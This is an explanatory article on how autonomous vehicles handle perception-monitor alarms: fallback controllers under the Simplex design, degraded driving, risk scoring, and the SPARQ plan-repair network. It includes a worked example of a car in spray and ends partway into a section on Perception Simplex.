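# How autonomous vehicles recover after a perception alarm: fallback controllers, degraded prediction and repair

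## What a perception alarm is and what can follow it

An autonomous vehicle steers and brakes according to an internal picture of the road. Its software builds this picture many times a second from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), largely using neural networks trained on labelled examples. The software sometimes makes mistakes, such as overlooking a cyclist, reporting an obstacle that does not exist or misjudging the distance to the car ahead, often without any outward sign of trouble. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal collisions under automated control for which public investigation reports exist. In three of them, the system had not detected an obstacle in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian because its classification of the person had changed. The paper cautions that these lapses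 did not necessarily cause the crashes.

Researchers have developed monitors for the perception system, the sensors and learned models that identify and locate what is around the vehicle. A perception monitor runs alongside this system and raises an alarm when the system's output looks unreliable. The monitor can raise an alarm when there is no fault (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is (a missed alarm). Even a correct alarm improves safety only if another part of the vehicle acts on it, and at ordinary road speeds there may be only a few seconds to do so.

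### From the sensors to the brakes

Most work on monitoring assumes a modular vehicle, in which separate pieces of software pass results down a chain. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, divide this chain into sensing, perception and control. Sensors collect raw data, which the perception subsystem uses to estimate where the vehicle is and what objects surround it. The control subsystem then plans a route, chooses manoeuvres, computes a trajectory and sends signals to the steering, motor and brakes.

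Between perception and planning, an autonomous vehicle usually makes a motion forecast, which estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained network for this. The network returns a probability distribution over future movements, because a driver at a junction may turn or go straight on.

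The literature confusingly uses "prediction" for both detection and motion forecasting. In machine learning, any model output is a prediction, including a detector's report of "pedestrian, 30 m ahead". In vehicle engineering, the word more often means a forecast of motion. The difference matters after an alarm because a detection error also affects the forecast. If the detector misses a car, that car gets no motion forecast, and the planner treats the space as free. A forecast can also fail when the detector has located every car correctly, for example because a driver swerves, but then there is no perception error for a perception monitor to detect.

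The monitor normally runs alongside the chain, reading data from one or more points and sending its alarm to the component that chooses the response. Other monitors attach further down the chain; *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists some that check planned trajectories and intervene when they detect a hazard. Vehicles without a modular chain need different checks. In a vision-language-action model, a single network takes in images and produces both written reasoning and a trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that compares the two. On the examples with reliable human labels, its best version detected inconsistencies with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.82.

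### What a monitor reads and what its alarm contains

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), sorts monitors largely by what they examine. Some check the inputs, for instance by looking for water droplets in a camera image. Others compare a neural network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, with patterns from training. Others check the outputs for implausible behaviour, such as an object that keeps appearing and vanishing in successive video frames. Monitors can also test whether sensors agree, for example by laying lidar points over the camera's map of the scene. Such comparisons are powerful for checking geometry but of little use for checking meaning, because lidar points can confirm that something stands in the road but hardly whether a sign reads 50 or 80.

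Alarms also differ in what they contain, which largely determines how the vehicle can respond. The simplest alarm is a flag. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a recent monitor of this type for lidar. The monitor takes five simple statistics from each channel of a detector's internal layers, follows them over four frames and outputs the probability that the detector has just missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead. The alarm does not identify the missed object or its location, or distinguish a complete omission from a detection more than 3 m out of place.

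The monitor also raises many false alarms. Of the 6,019 frames in the test set, 918 contained a miss. With the threshold set to catch 95% of those, the monitor also raised an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one. That works out to about 3,900 false alarms and 870 correct ones, so roughly four in five alarms would be false, and a vehicle that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. A threshold that catches only half of the misses lowers the false-alarm rate to 23.9%. Yatbaz and colleagues present *TRIM* as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

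A more informative alarm names the faulty component. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which infers what is wrong. The paper argues that identification is useful because faults differ in severity and so may call for different responses. In its example, a fusion module merges the obstacle lists from a camera detector and a lidar detector. The monitor tests whether the modules' outputs are consistent and, in its deterministic version, searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. In a driving simulator running the open-source Apollo driving software, the paper's monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds and gave enough notice to stop before an accident in realistic scenarios. The method depends on redundancy, because the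 number of independent tests the system allows limits how many simultaneous faults the monitor can tell apart.

The most informative alarms let the vehicle build an alternative description of the scene. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle that the camera misses, and the fusion module rejects the radar detection. In the design of Antonante and colleagues, the alarm lists the active failure modes and includes diagnostic data such as the rejected detection. The vehicle can use this information to reconstruct a plausible scene that includes the obstacle. The radar gives the obstacle's position and speed but may not give its class, so the reconstruction has to allow for a car, a pedestrian or something else.

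A vehicle may need little information about an obstacle to brake for it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that avoiding a collision requires only the obstacle's distance, within a known margin of error, and a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. Knowing the obstacle's class and full dimensions helps the vehicle drive well, but it can stop without them. It does not always need to stop. A car that perception missed does not make the current plan unsafe if that car is driving away on the far side of the road.

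### Three groups of response

Although the stated purpose of the monitoring literature is safety, Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies end with the alarm and do not investigate how the system should respond. They sort the existing responses into three groups.

*Switching the control system.* The vehicle hands control from the nominal system (the full driving software used when no alarm is active) to a simpler fallback controller that does not depend on the suspect component. This is the most widely used and most straightforward response, and it descends from an older control engineering design called Simplex. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) likewise describes the alarm as a trigger for handing over to a "less-capable-but-safe system", a human operator or a fail-safe mode.

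A fallback controller also has to know where the obstacles are. Ferreira and colleagues point out that in vision-based systems, it is hard to design a simple controller that can estimate its surroundings without machine learning. Designers therefore often rely on a human driver or emergency braking instead. Neither is safe everywhere, because a human may not react fast enough and a car that brakes to a halt on a motorway creates a new hazard.

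*Enhancing the prediction at once.* Here "prediction" means the perception output. The vehicle keeps its normal controller and tries to improve the suspect output during the same drive, usually within milliseconds. It can clean the input, for example by removing haze or water drops from an image, or alter the output directly. It can also replace a failing component with a backup sensor or a second model and compute the result again.

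Correction works only for some causes of an alarm. Cleaning the image helps against fog, but if a dog runs into the road and the model has no category for dogs, a sharper image won't help the model classify it. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the response to unfamiliar objects should not rely on getting a better answer from the same model. An alarm that doesn't identify its cause is therefore an awkward starting point for correction.

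*Improving the system in the long run.* The vehicle stores the sensor data from around the time of the alarm, and its manufacturer later labels the data and retrains the model. This makes the same failure rarer, but it doesn't help the people who were in the car when the alarm occurred.

A single alarm can start more than one of these responses. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), one monitor compares the outputs of several perception models with thresholds from a hazard analysis. When one model diverges, the system merges the validated outputs of the others and continues driving with them. A second monitor looks for anomalies unlike anything in training, and the system switches to a fallback perception path when it finds one. Both monitors also start a recording for later analysis, so correction and repair begin at the same time.

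The scheme has no clear place for a fourth option, degraded prediction. In this option, the vehicle keeps using its perception output and motion forecasts but treats them as more uncertain, so it leaves wider gaps or slows down. The closest idea in the survey is that when a model can't clearly distinguish "car" from "truck", the system could fall back on the broader class "vehicle", which is less specific but more likely to be correct. Applied to positions and speeds, the same idea falls somewhere between correcting the output and abandoning it.

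### Operating limits, stable states and error bounds

Alarms are often based on detecting out-of-distribution input, which is sensor data unlike the data on which a model was trained. Most networks are trained under what Rahman and colleagues call a closed-world assumption, which holds that every input belongs to one of a fixed set of known categories and that the test data come from the same source as the training data. This assumption fails on real roads. However, unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output, and a perception model that handles a new street correctly may still miss a pedestrian in an ordinary scene. Ferreira and colleagues report that most detectors of out-of-distribution input produce many false positives and false negatives when they are judged by whether the model actually erred. They argue that evaluations should judge monitors by their ability to catch wrong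 outputs.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. The maker declares it in advance, and rain is one of the conditions it typically specifies. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standards ISO 34502 and ISO 34503 require tests of automated driving to specify environmental conditions such as weather, visibility and the state of the road surface. The declared domain can easily differ from the conditions covered by the training data. Moderate rain may lie inside the domain although the training data contain little of it, and a vehicle can leave the domain, for example by leaving the mapped area, while every image still resembles the training data. Sensor tests do not settle where a limit on rain should lie. The paper cites one lidar experiment in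 which the number of points returned from a target fell as artificial rain grew heavier and then partly recovered at the highest setting, probably because the nozzles produced different drops.

When a vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The driving action meant to bring it there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. Which condition counts as minimal risk depends on the place. Stopping on a hard shoulder is better than stopping in a live lane, but stopping in the lane may be better than trying to reach the shoulder without reliable perception. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, an alarm can trigger such a manoeuvre in a Level 4 vehicle, which has to manage without human help, or a handover in a Level 3 vehicle, where a person must be ready to take over on request.

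Conformal prediction, finally, is a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set thresholds or error bounds with a chosen error rate. Suppose an engineer wants a bound on the error in the lidar's distance to the car ahead, and wants it to hold nine times in ten. She takes 19 recorded moments that played no part in training and for which she knows the true distance, and sorts the 19 errors by size. With n examples and a tolerated error rate α, the bound is the error at rank

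k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 1.4 m, the vehicle treats each new distance as correct to within 1.4 m.

If the new moment comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, whatever the distribution of the errors. The probability that it falls within the bound is therefore 18/20, or 90%, ignoring ties. The same method can set a monitor's alarm threshold.

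That proviso may fail after an alarm, because errors recorded on dry roads are a poor guide to errors in spray. If the two differ, the 90% no longer holds. The figure is also an average over many repetitions, so it does not apply to each type of situation separately. A bound on distance error also does not protect against a car that the detector missed altogether, because the vehicle has no reported distance to add 1.4 m to.

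### A car in spray

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a wet main road when a van overtakes, cuts in ahead and throws up spray. The spray makes the camera-based detector unreliable, and the monitor raises an alarm. The lidar still works, but at shorter range. We assume here that it detects obstacles reliably up to 40 m.

In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021) fitted a spray machine to one vehicle and had it overtake and cut in front of another that carried a camera, two lidars and a radar, in runs at 60 and 80 km/h. The spray blocked the camera for up to four seconds, even with the wipers on. *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a set of labelled recordings from similar drives on an airstrip, shows that a camera can also lose the vehicle ahead when wipers cover it, spray blurs it, or sunlight reflected from the wet surface overexposes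 the image.

The example assumes that the lidar still works in spray. That is reasonable for some hardware, but even then false obstacles are likely. Walz and colleagues tested two lidars. One could not clean itself, and droplets blocked it so badly that the detector could not find the spraying vehicle. The other threw off the water because its whole housing spins, but it recorded a 22 m cloud of clutter behind the van at 100 km/h, and the detector reported objects inside the cloud that did not exist. Only the radar tracked the van throughout.

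How much room does the car need? During a delay of t seconds before the brakes act, it covers v·t metres at speed v. Braking at a constant deceleration a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

With a delay of 0.5 s, the car covers 10 m before it begins to slow. Firm braking at 4 m/s² adds 50 m, for a total of 60 m, while braking at 8 m/s² adds 25 m, for a total of 35 m. Braking at 8 m/s² is close to the limit of what tyres can deliver on a dry road, so it would be unwise to rely on it in spray, which forms only on a wet one. Both totals are for a stationary obstacle on level ground. A braking car ahead leaves more room because it also travels some distance before it stops.

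The table lists these totals alongside some of the times a response may take. The distances for the computing steps and the blocked camera are the reported times multiplied by 20 m/s.

| Event | Time | Distance covered from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fault identification by the monitor of Antonante and colleagues | under 5 ms | under 0.1 m |
| Lidar-only obstacle detection, as timed by Bansal and colleagues on a small onboard computer | 40 ms | 0.8 m |
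| Assumed delay before the brakes act | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Full stop at 8 m/s², with the delay | 3.0 s | 35 m |
| Longest camera blockage measured by Walz and colleagues | 4 s | 80 m |
| Full stop at 4 m/s², with the delay | 5.5 s | 60 m |

The car cannot wait for the camera to recover, because at constant speed it would travel 80 m with a view of 40 m. Computing adds little delay if the methods are as fast as these. The important delay is the time the vehicle takes to commit to a response.

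If the fallback controller brakes hard, the car stops 5 m short of an obstacle that the lidar detects at 40 m. With firm braking, it does not stop in time. At full speed the car covers 5 m in a quarter of a second, so if it first attempts an on-the-spot correction and switches to the fallback controller only after that fails, the attempt must add no more than 0.25 s to the half-second delay for the car to stop in time. A handover is harder still to accommodate, because even if the driver needs only two seconds to look up and grasp the situation, the car travels the whole 40 m in that time.

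If the car is to drive on in a degraded mode, it must slow down until it can stop within the distance it can detect. Bansal and colleagues likewise derive speed limits from the distance at which the lidar is certain to detect an obstacle and the vehicle's braking ability. With a detection distance d = 40 m, a delay t = 0.5 s and braking a = 4 m/s², the formula gives v = 16 m/s, or about 58 km/h. The car needs one second of firm braking to slow to that speed and, including the delay, travels 28 m before reaching it. If a stationary obstacle appears at the edge of its view during those 28 m, the car must brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop in time. For longer-term repair, the vehicle must also save the sensor data from these few seconds so that its maker can learn from them.

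## Deciding whether an alarm needs a response

The car in spray had good reason to react, because it could no longer see as far as its stopping distance. Many alarms are less serious. A monitor that only reports missed objects raises the same alarm whether the perception system has missed a parked car two lanes away, which the vehicle would pass without incident, or a pedestrian crossing ahead, whom it would hit if it kept to its current plan.

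A task-relevant failure is a perception failure that would make the vehicle's current plan unsafe. Failing to detect a car in the next lane does no harm while the vehicle keeps to its own lane, but is dangerous once the planner decides to change lanes. The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it matters. A large error in the speed of a distant cyclist may not matter at all, while a small error in the speed of an oncoming car can matter a great deal if the vehicle is about to turn across its path.

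### How often perception errors matter

Most perception errors on public driving data would have required little or no reaction. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of three detection and tracking systems on the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets. They calculated the hardest braking the vehicle would have needed to avoid each missed road user, and how much speed it would have lost by braking for each phantom (a reported object that did not exist). Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. On nuScenes, 70% to 84% of the missed road users required braking of less than 2 m/s², which is comfortable for passengers.

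The remaining errors probably include many harmless ones too. The calculation ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. It also needs the true position of every object, so engineers can use it to rank recorded failures, but a vehicle cannot use it while driving.

Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often better perception changes what the vehicle does. They ran the same camera detector at low and high resolution on 3,376 nuScenes frames and passed each result to a simple braking controller. The higher resolution changed the controller's loss, a penalty for braking too little, braking needlessly or changing commands, in 273 frames, or 8%. Across their datasets and controllers, between 34% and 62% of the changes increased the loss. In one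 frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but its estimated position was inside, so the controller braked hard. Cong and Luong score single decisions against recorded scenes, so their figures do not show how such errors would affect a whole drive.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a monitor by how much safety it adds and how much its unnecessary interventions reduce the perception system's availability.

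### From the alarm to a new plan

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposes much the same procedure as Antonante and colleagues for finding the failures that matter. In the earlier example, the camera misses an obstacle, so the fusion module leaves it out even though the radar has detected it. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the obstacle is 25 m ahead, moving towards the road.

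The radar detection moves consistently from frame to frame, so the monitor infers that the camera is wrong. A scene generator then produces several plausible scenes with the obstacle put back, varying its class and, within the radar's margin of error, its position and speed. The true scene has to be among them, so at least one part of the perception system must have detected the obstacle correctly.

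The vehicle then tests its current plan in these scenes. It forecasts how everyone will move and scores the plan, for example by the time remaining before a collision. It keeps the plan if the score is good and otherwise looks for another that does well in the same scenes. Antonante and colleagues only compute the score, which can trigger a safety manoeuvre, while Chakraborty and colleagues also search for the new plan.

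All of this has to happen while the vehicle still has room to act. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 review, advises that monitors trigger an intervention before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking. With the half-second brake delay and firm braking of 4 m/s² from the spray example, the vehicle needs 17.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. That leaves 7.5 m, or 0.75 s, for the entire procedure.

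The procedure also needs a list of objects, so that the generator can add the missing object to it. End-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, may not have such a list. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, argues that existing safety assessments do not capture how degraded perception affects the decisions of these systems.

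### Scoring by what is physically possible

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a road user could reach within a given time, subject to limits on steering and acceleration. The set of these states is called the road user's forward reachable tube. If the autonomous vehicle's plan crosses the tube of a car that the perception system missed, the plan counts as unsafe. The method does not require guessing what the other driver intends to do.

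The tube of positions a road user could reach grows quickly. A car that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² can move ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 m sideways in one second and 9 m in three seconds. An oncoming car could cross into the vehicle's lane in that distance, so the method treats ordinary two-way traffic as a possible collision. Kaul and colleagues found that a filter based on reachable sets kept 98% of missed-object tracks as possible collisions, while a stricter test that moved each road user along a single predicted path kept only 2%. The stricter test can miss collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause, so the true figure is not necessarily close to 2%.

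A tube also ignores timing. The plan may cross a point that the other car could reach only two seconds later. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability accounts for timing by treating the encounter as a game between two drivers, usually one in which one driver tries to avoid a collision and the other tries to cause it. According to *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022), the calculation produces a measure of how close the cars are to a collision and a set of controls that keep them from getting closer to one. Antonante and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues compare their methods with a harsher version in which both drivers steer towards a collision. Engineers can solve the game in advance, so the vehicle only has to look up the answer.

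### Scoring by what is likely

Antonante and colleagues instead use a trained forecasting network to sample likely futures. They draw 1,000 futures from the scene as the vehicle perceives it and 1,000 from the plausible scenes, and give each a cost that rises with danger. Let A be the cost of a perceived future, B the cost of a plausible one and θ the highest cost that the planner is willing to accept. The relative scenario risk is

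R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

the probability that the plausible scene is too dangerous when the perceived scene looks acceptable. The acceptable cost differs between a motorway and a traffic jam, so θ is not a fixed number. The method sets it at a high quantile p of the perceived costs, such as the 95th percentile.

Because the risk is relative, it measures only the danger that the perception failure adds to what the vehicle has already detected. Suppose a car cuts in front of the vehicle, and the perception system detects it correctly but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. The situation is dangerous, but the relative risk stays low because the perception error adds little to the danger.

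The two sets of futures come from separate samples, so the method cannot tell which futures belong together. It therefore works with a lower bound. If v is the share of plausible futures with a cost of at most θ, then R is at least 1 − v/p, however the two sets are related. The vehicle raises an alarm when this bound exceeds a threshold γ, which Antonante and colleagues set at 0.9. They also allow for sampling error with a margin

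ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

which is 0.039 for n = 1,000 samples and α = 0.1. With p = 0.95, the rule takes the 989th lowest perceived cost as its limit and raises an alarm if at most 56 of the 1,000 plausible futures stay within it.

This condition is strict. If a missed pedestrian steps into the road in 30% of the plausible futures, and only those futures are dangerous, the method does not raise an alarm. A lower γ would make the method more sensitive, but the right value depends on how harmful a needless reaction would be.

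Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 scenarios they designed in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives, adding faults such as missing road users, phantom objects and wrong speeds. Twenty-four scenarios ended in a collision. With p = 0.99, relative risk identified 22 of the 24 and raised 5 false alarms, while the reported rates for the two-driver game work out to 23 collisions identified and 71 false alarms. The first alarm came an average of 4.7 s before the collision (median 3.0 s).

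The comparison between the perceived and plausible scenes probably contributed more to the improvement than the switch from possible to likely motion. A third method used the same forecasting network to estimate the probability of a collision but compared it with a fixed threshold, and it raised about 57 false alarms at its best setting.

The statistical guarantee does not cover the best test result, which used p = 0.99 and 1,000 samples. At those settings, the formula gives a quantile of 0.99 + 0.039, which is above the maximum of 1. The guarantee would need about 15,000 samples. The method also takes 0.29 s on average on a desktop computer, longer than the quarter of a second that the car in spray had to spare.

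### SPARQ: one network for scoring and repair

To make the procedure faster, Chakraborty and colleagues built SPARQ (Safety evaluation for Perception And Recovery Q-network), a neural network that approximates the last three steps: generating plausible scenes, scoring the plan and finding a new one. The "Q" refers to the Q-function of reinforcement learning, which scores an action (here, a driving plan) in a given situation, but SPARQ learns from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

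The network takes three inputs. The first describes the scene, including the map and the recent movements of the vehicle and surrounding road users. The second is the perception monitor's estimate of the position and velocity of a missed road user. The third is the plan to be scored. SPARQ relates these inputs to one another with attention, the mechanism used in language models, and assigns the plan to a safety class.

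To make the training data, Chakraborty and colleagues took scenes from the Las Vegas part of nuPlan and picked a random location in each. If a road user was nearby, they deleted it, had a planner generate plans for the edited scene, and scored those plans in the original scene. If none was nearby, the planner used the original scene and they added a road user to the scene used for scoring. This produced about 1.5 million scenes.

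The score is based on a ranked list of rules. Avoiding a collision comes first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, keeping to the speed limit, making progress and following the lane. A plan that breaks the speed limit to avoid a crash therefore scores better than one that obeys the limit and crashes. Plans that score above 225 points count as safe, those from 150 to 225 as risky and those below 150 as safety-critical. Chakraborty and colleagues chose these thresholds from the distribution of scores, so the classes do not correspond to measured collision risks.

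The planner that produces these scores assumes that vehicles keep to their lanes and pedestrians continue at a constant velocity. SPARQ therefore covers fewer likely motions than the method of Antonante and colleagues, which samples many futures. If SPARQ learns from these scores as labels, it will tend to treat a missed pedestrian standing at the kerb as if they will stay there.

SPARQ repairs an unsafe plan by replacing it with one from a set of alternatives that the vehicle can physically drive. In one test scene, it avoided a car that perception had missed by changing to the left lane, after rejecting the right lane because another car was there. In another, it found no safe plan and chose a risky one that left the road to pass the missed car. Chakraborty and colleagues explain on their project page that SPARQ returns the least risky plan when it finds no safe one. The reachable tube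 rejected the manoeuvres in both scenes and would have accepted only a complete stop.

The table shows how well each method identified safety-critical plans in the validation data. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were critical, and recall is the share of critical plans that the method flagged. The last two columns convert these rates into numbers of plans. The 3D tube assumes that the missed road user keeps a constant speed, while the 4D tube allows for acceleration and braking.

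| Method | Precision | Recall | Critical plans missed, per 1,000 | Other plans flagged, per 1,000 critical plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 0.72 | 0.92 | 80 | about 360 |
| 3D reachable tube | 0.35 | 0.92 | 80 | about 1,710 |
| 4D reachable tube | 0.30 | 0.99 | 10 | about 2,310 |
| Two-driver game | 0.23 | 0.94 | 60 | about 3,150 |

SPARQ raises far fewer false alarms than the 4D tube but misses eight times as many critical plans. It is clearly better than the 3D tube, which misses as many as SPARQ. The two-driver game has the lowest precision, probably because it does not use the vehicle's plan and assumes the vehicle itself will steer towards a collision.

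Reachability analysis covers the worst case only for the motion model it uses. The reachability methods missed some cases because their equations of motion ruled out movements that the simpler model in the labelling planner allowed. The comparison also favours SPARQ somewhat, because it was trained on labels produced by the same planner and scoring rules as the test labels.

SPARQ scores about 256 plans in 0.024 s and needs another 0.006 s to propose an alternative. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.6 m in those 0.03 s. The original planner takes about 0.05 s for the same task.

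These tests score plans but do not show what happens when a vehicle follows them. The final version, *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adds closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions affect what happens next, in the simulators CARLA and Isaac Sim. Its abstract reports that adding SPARQ to a planner made driving five times safer but reduced performance by 10%. When trained only in simulation and run on real data from nuPlan, the network improved safety by 10%. The two gains come from different tests and may use different measures, but the difference is a reason not to expect a fivefold improvement on real roads. The final version also puts more emphasis on using SPARQ to trigger a fallback policy than on repairing the plan.

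### When the monitor gives the wrong position

In the preprint's tests, SPARQ received the exact position and velocity of the road user that Chakraborty and colleagues had deleted. A real monitor would have to estimate them. Antonante and colleagues added noise to their plausible scenes, with standard deviations of 0.2 m in position, 0.1 m/s in speed and 0.1 radians in heading. In a straight-line forecast for a missed car moving at 10 m/s, a heading error of 0.1 radians becomes a sideways position error of about 3 m after three seconds, which is nearly the width of a lane.

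Chakraborty and colleagues moved a hypothetical missed road user around one scene to see how SPARQ's output changed. SPARQ classified the plan as critical when the road user was near the vehicle and safe when the road user was at the edge of the map. This mainly shows that the output varies sensibly with position, although they describe it as evidence of robustness. Near the boundary between critical and safe positions, a small error can reverse the output. If the monitor places a pedestrian on the pavement when she is in the road, SPARQ may classify a plan that hits her as safe. A more useful test would add realistic errors to the monitor's output and measure how far recall falls, but the preprint does not include one.

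Plan repair also depends on the vehicle perceiving the rest of the scene correctly. The preprint assumes that only one road user is missing and that the vehicle knows the states of the others accurately. But a camera fault that hides a car ahead could also hide one in the next lane, and a lane change might then avoid one collision but cause another. Braking in the same lane depends less on what is beside the vehicle, although it can still endanger traffic behind.

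Some monitors check position and speed directly. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) combines sensor checks with plausibility checks and reports reliably detecting errors large enough to be dangerous in realistic situations. If the remaining error has a known limit, the vehicle could test its plan against many positions within that limit and act on the worst result. SPARQ may be fast enough. If it can process 256 positions as quickly as 256 plans, one pass could cover a 7.5 m by 7.5 m area at half-metre intervals, though only for one assumed velocity.

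### When the alarm is only a flag

A simple flag doesn't specify an object for the scene generator to add. With the lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues, the missed road user could be anywhere in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide. SPARQ could in principle test a road user at each point on a 2 m grid over that corridor, which would need only about 160 positions. But almost any plan to drive on is unsafe if a stationary car might be just ahead, so the vehicle would have to brake at nearly every alarm. To avoid this, it needs some way to rule positions out, such as an independent sensor that shows part of the road is clear.

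Antonante and colleagues suggest another approach, borrowed from research on hidden road users, which is to add possible road users to areas the vehicle cannot see. *OA-MPC* (2022), a planner for mobile robots, uses reachability analysis to keep clear of moving obstacles that may emerge from such areas. These methods work well when the unseen area is small, such as the space behind a parked van. But a detector can also miss a person in plain view, in which case any part of the road may be occupied.

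Designers can also make alarms more selective. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict when a detector has missed a person, using knowledge from a large pretrained model to find errors that the detector's internal activations do not reveal. Focusing on people reduces alarms about less important objects, but a missed person on a distant pavement still triggers one. Yatbaz and colleagues select by location, using a corridor about three lanes wide, which includes many road users that the vehicle will safely pass.

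A flag may still be useful if it comes early. Yatbaz and colleagues also trained their monitor to predict misses before they happen. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a frame with a miss than to one without, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for a frame 1.5 s later. Part of the performance at 1.5 s may reflect misses that had already begun and lasted for several frames. If the warning does come before a miss, the vehicle can use the time to slow down gently, which shortens its stopping distance wherever the missed road user is.

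## Switching to a simpler controller, and switching back

When an alarm calls for a response, the vehicle can switch to a fallback controller. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying design, Simplex, to 1994 work by Lui Sha and others, who wanted to test new, complex controllers safely on safety-critical machines. Sha also co-wrote *Perception Simplex*, which adapts the idea to vehicles that fail to detect obstacles.

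### The switching rule

A Simplex system has two controllers and a decision module. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. The simple controller does less (in a car, perhaps it only brakes), but engineers can analyse how it will behave. In the notation of *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), the command that reaches the machine is

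C = W₁·C_high + W₂·C_simple,

where the weights are normally 1 and 0. The decision module changes them to 0 and 1 when the high-performance controller is about to endanger the machine.

The difficult part is choosing the moment. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. If the machine is in state s and the high-performance controller proposes action a, a model of the machine gives the next state, f(s, a). Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), require that

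f(s, a) ∉ R ⇒ switch.

The module must switch if the proposed action would take the machine out of R, and it may switch earlier. If the machine starts in R, every action that the module accepts leads to another state in R. When the module rejects an action, the machine is still in R, so the simple controller can take over safely. The argument does not depend on how the high-performance controller works, which is why it appeals to people who want to use neural networks.

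Suppose a car's simple controller brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, and a stationary obstacle lies g metres ahead. R contains every combination of gap g and speed v (in m/s) for which 0.5v + v²/8 ≤ g. At 20 m/s the car needs 60 m to stop. If the module decides every 0.1 s, the car covers 2 m between decisions. At a gap of 61 m the car is still inside R, but another step at constant speed would reduce the gap to 59 m, so the module has to brake now. A module that checked only the current state would brake one step later, when the gap was 1 m too short for the car to stop.

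For most machines R has no simple formula. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that balances upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. They approximated R by an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1,

and used optimisation to choose the matrix P that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible inside the true set. Their module checks the current state and does not look one step ahead, because the processor had little time to spare and the ellipsoid underestimates the true set anyway. When they sampled the edge of the ellipsoid and varied the model's parameters by 5%, they found no state that the simple controller could not recover. As they acknowledge, sampling cannot rule one out.

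### Why perception breaks the design

The rule requires the decision module to have the correct state, and Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe all of it. That is reasonable for the pendulum, where sensors on the joints measure both angles directly. A car, however, gets the gap to the nearest obstacle from its perception system. If that system misses a stopped lorry, the estimated gap is too long, the estimated state is well inside R, and the decision module does not switch.

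A separate perception monitor can force the switch to a simple controller, but if that controller uses the same detector to find obstacles, it will drive into the lorry too. It also cannot just brake at every alarm, because current monitors raise too many false ones. The fallback controller therefore needs its own way of finding obstacles that does not share the detector's fault and is simple enough to analyse. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier Simplex designs for vehicles dealt with control, planning and imprecise measurements, but not with obstacles that perception missed entirely.

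### Perception Simplex: finding obstacles without naming them

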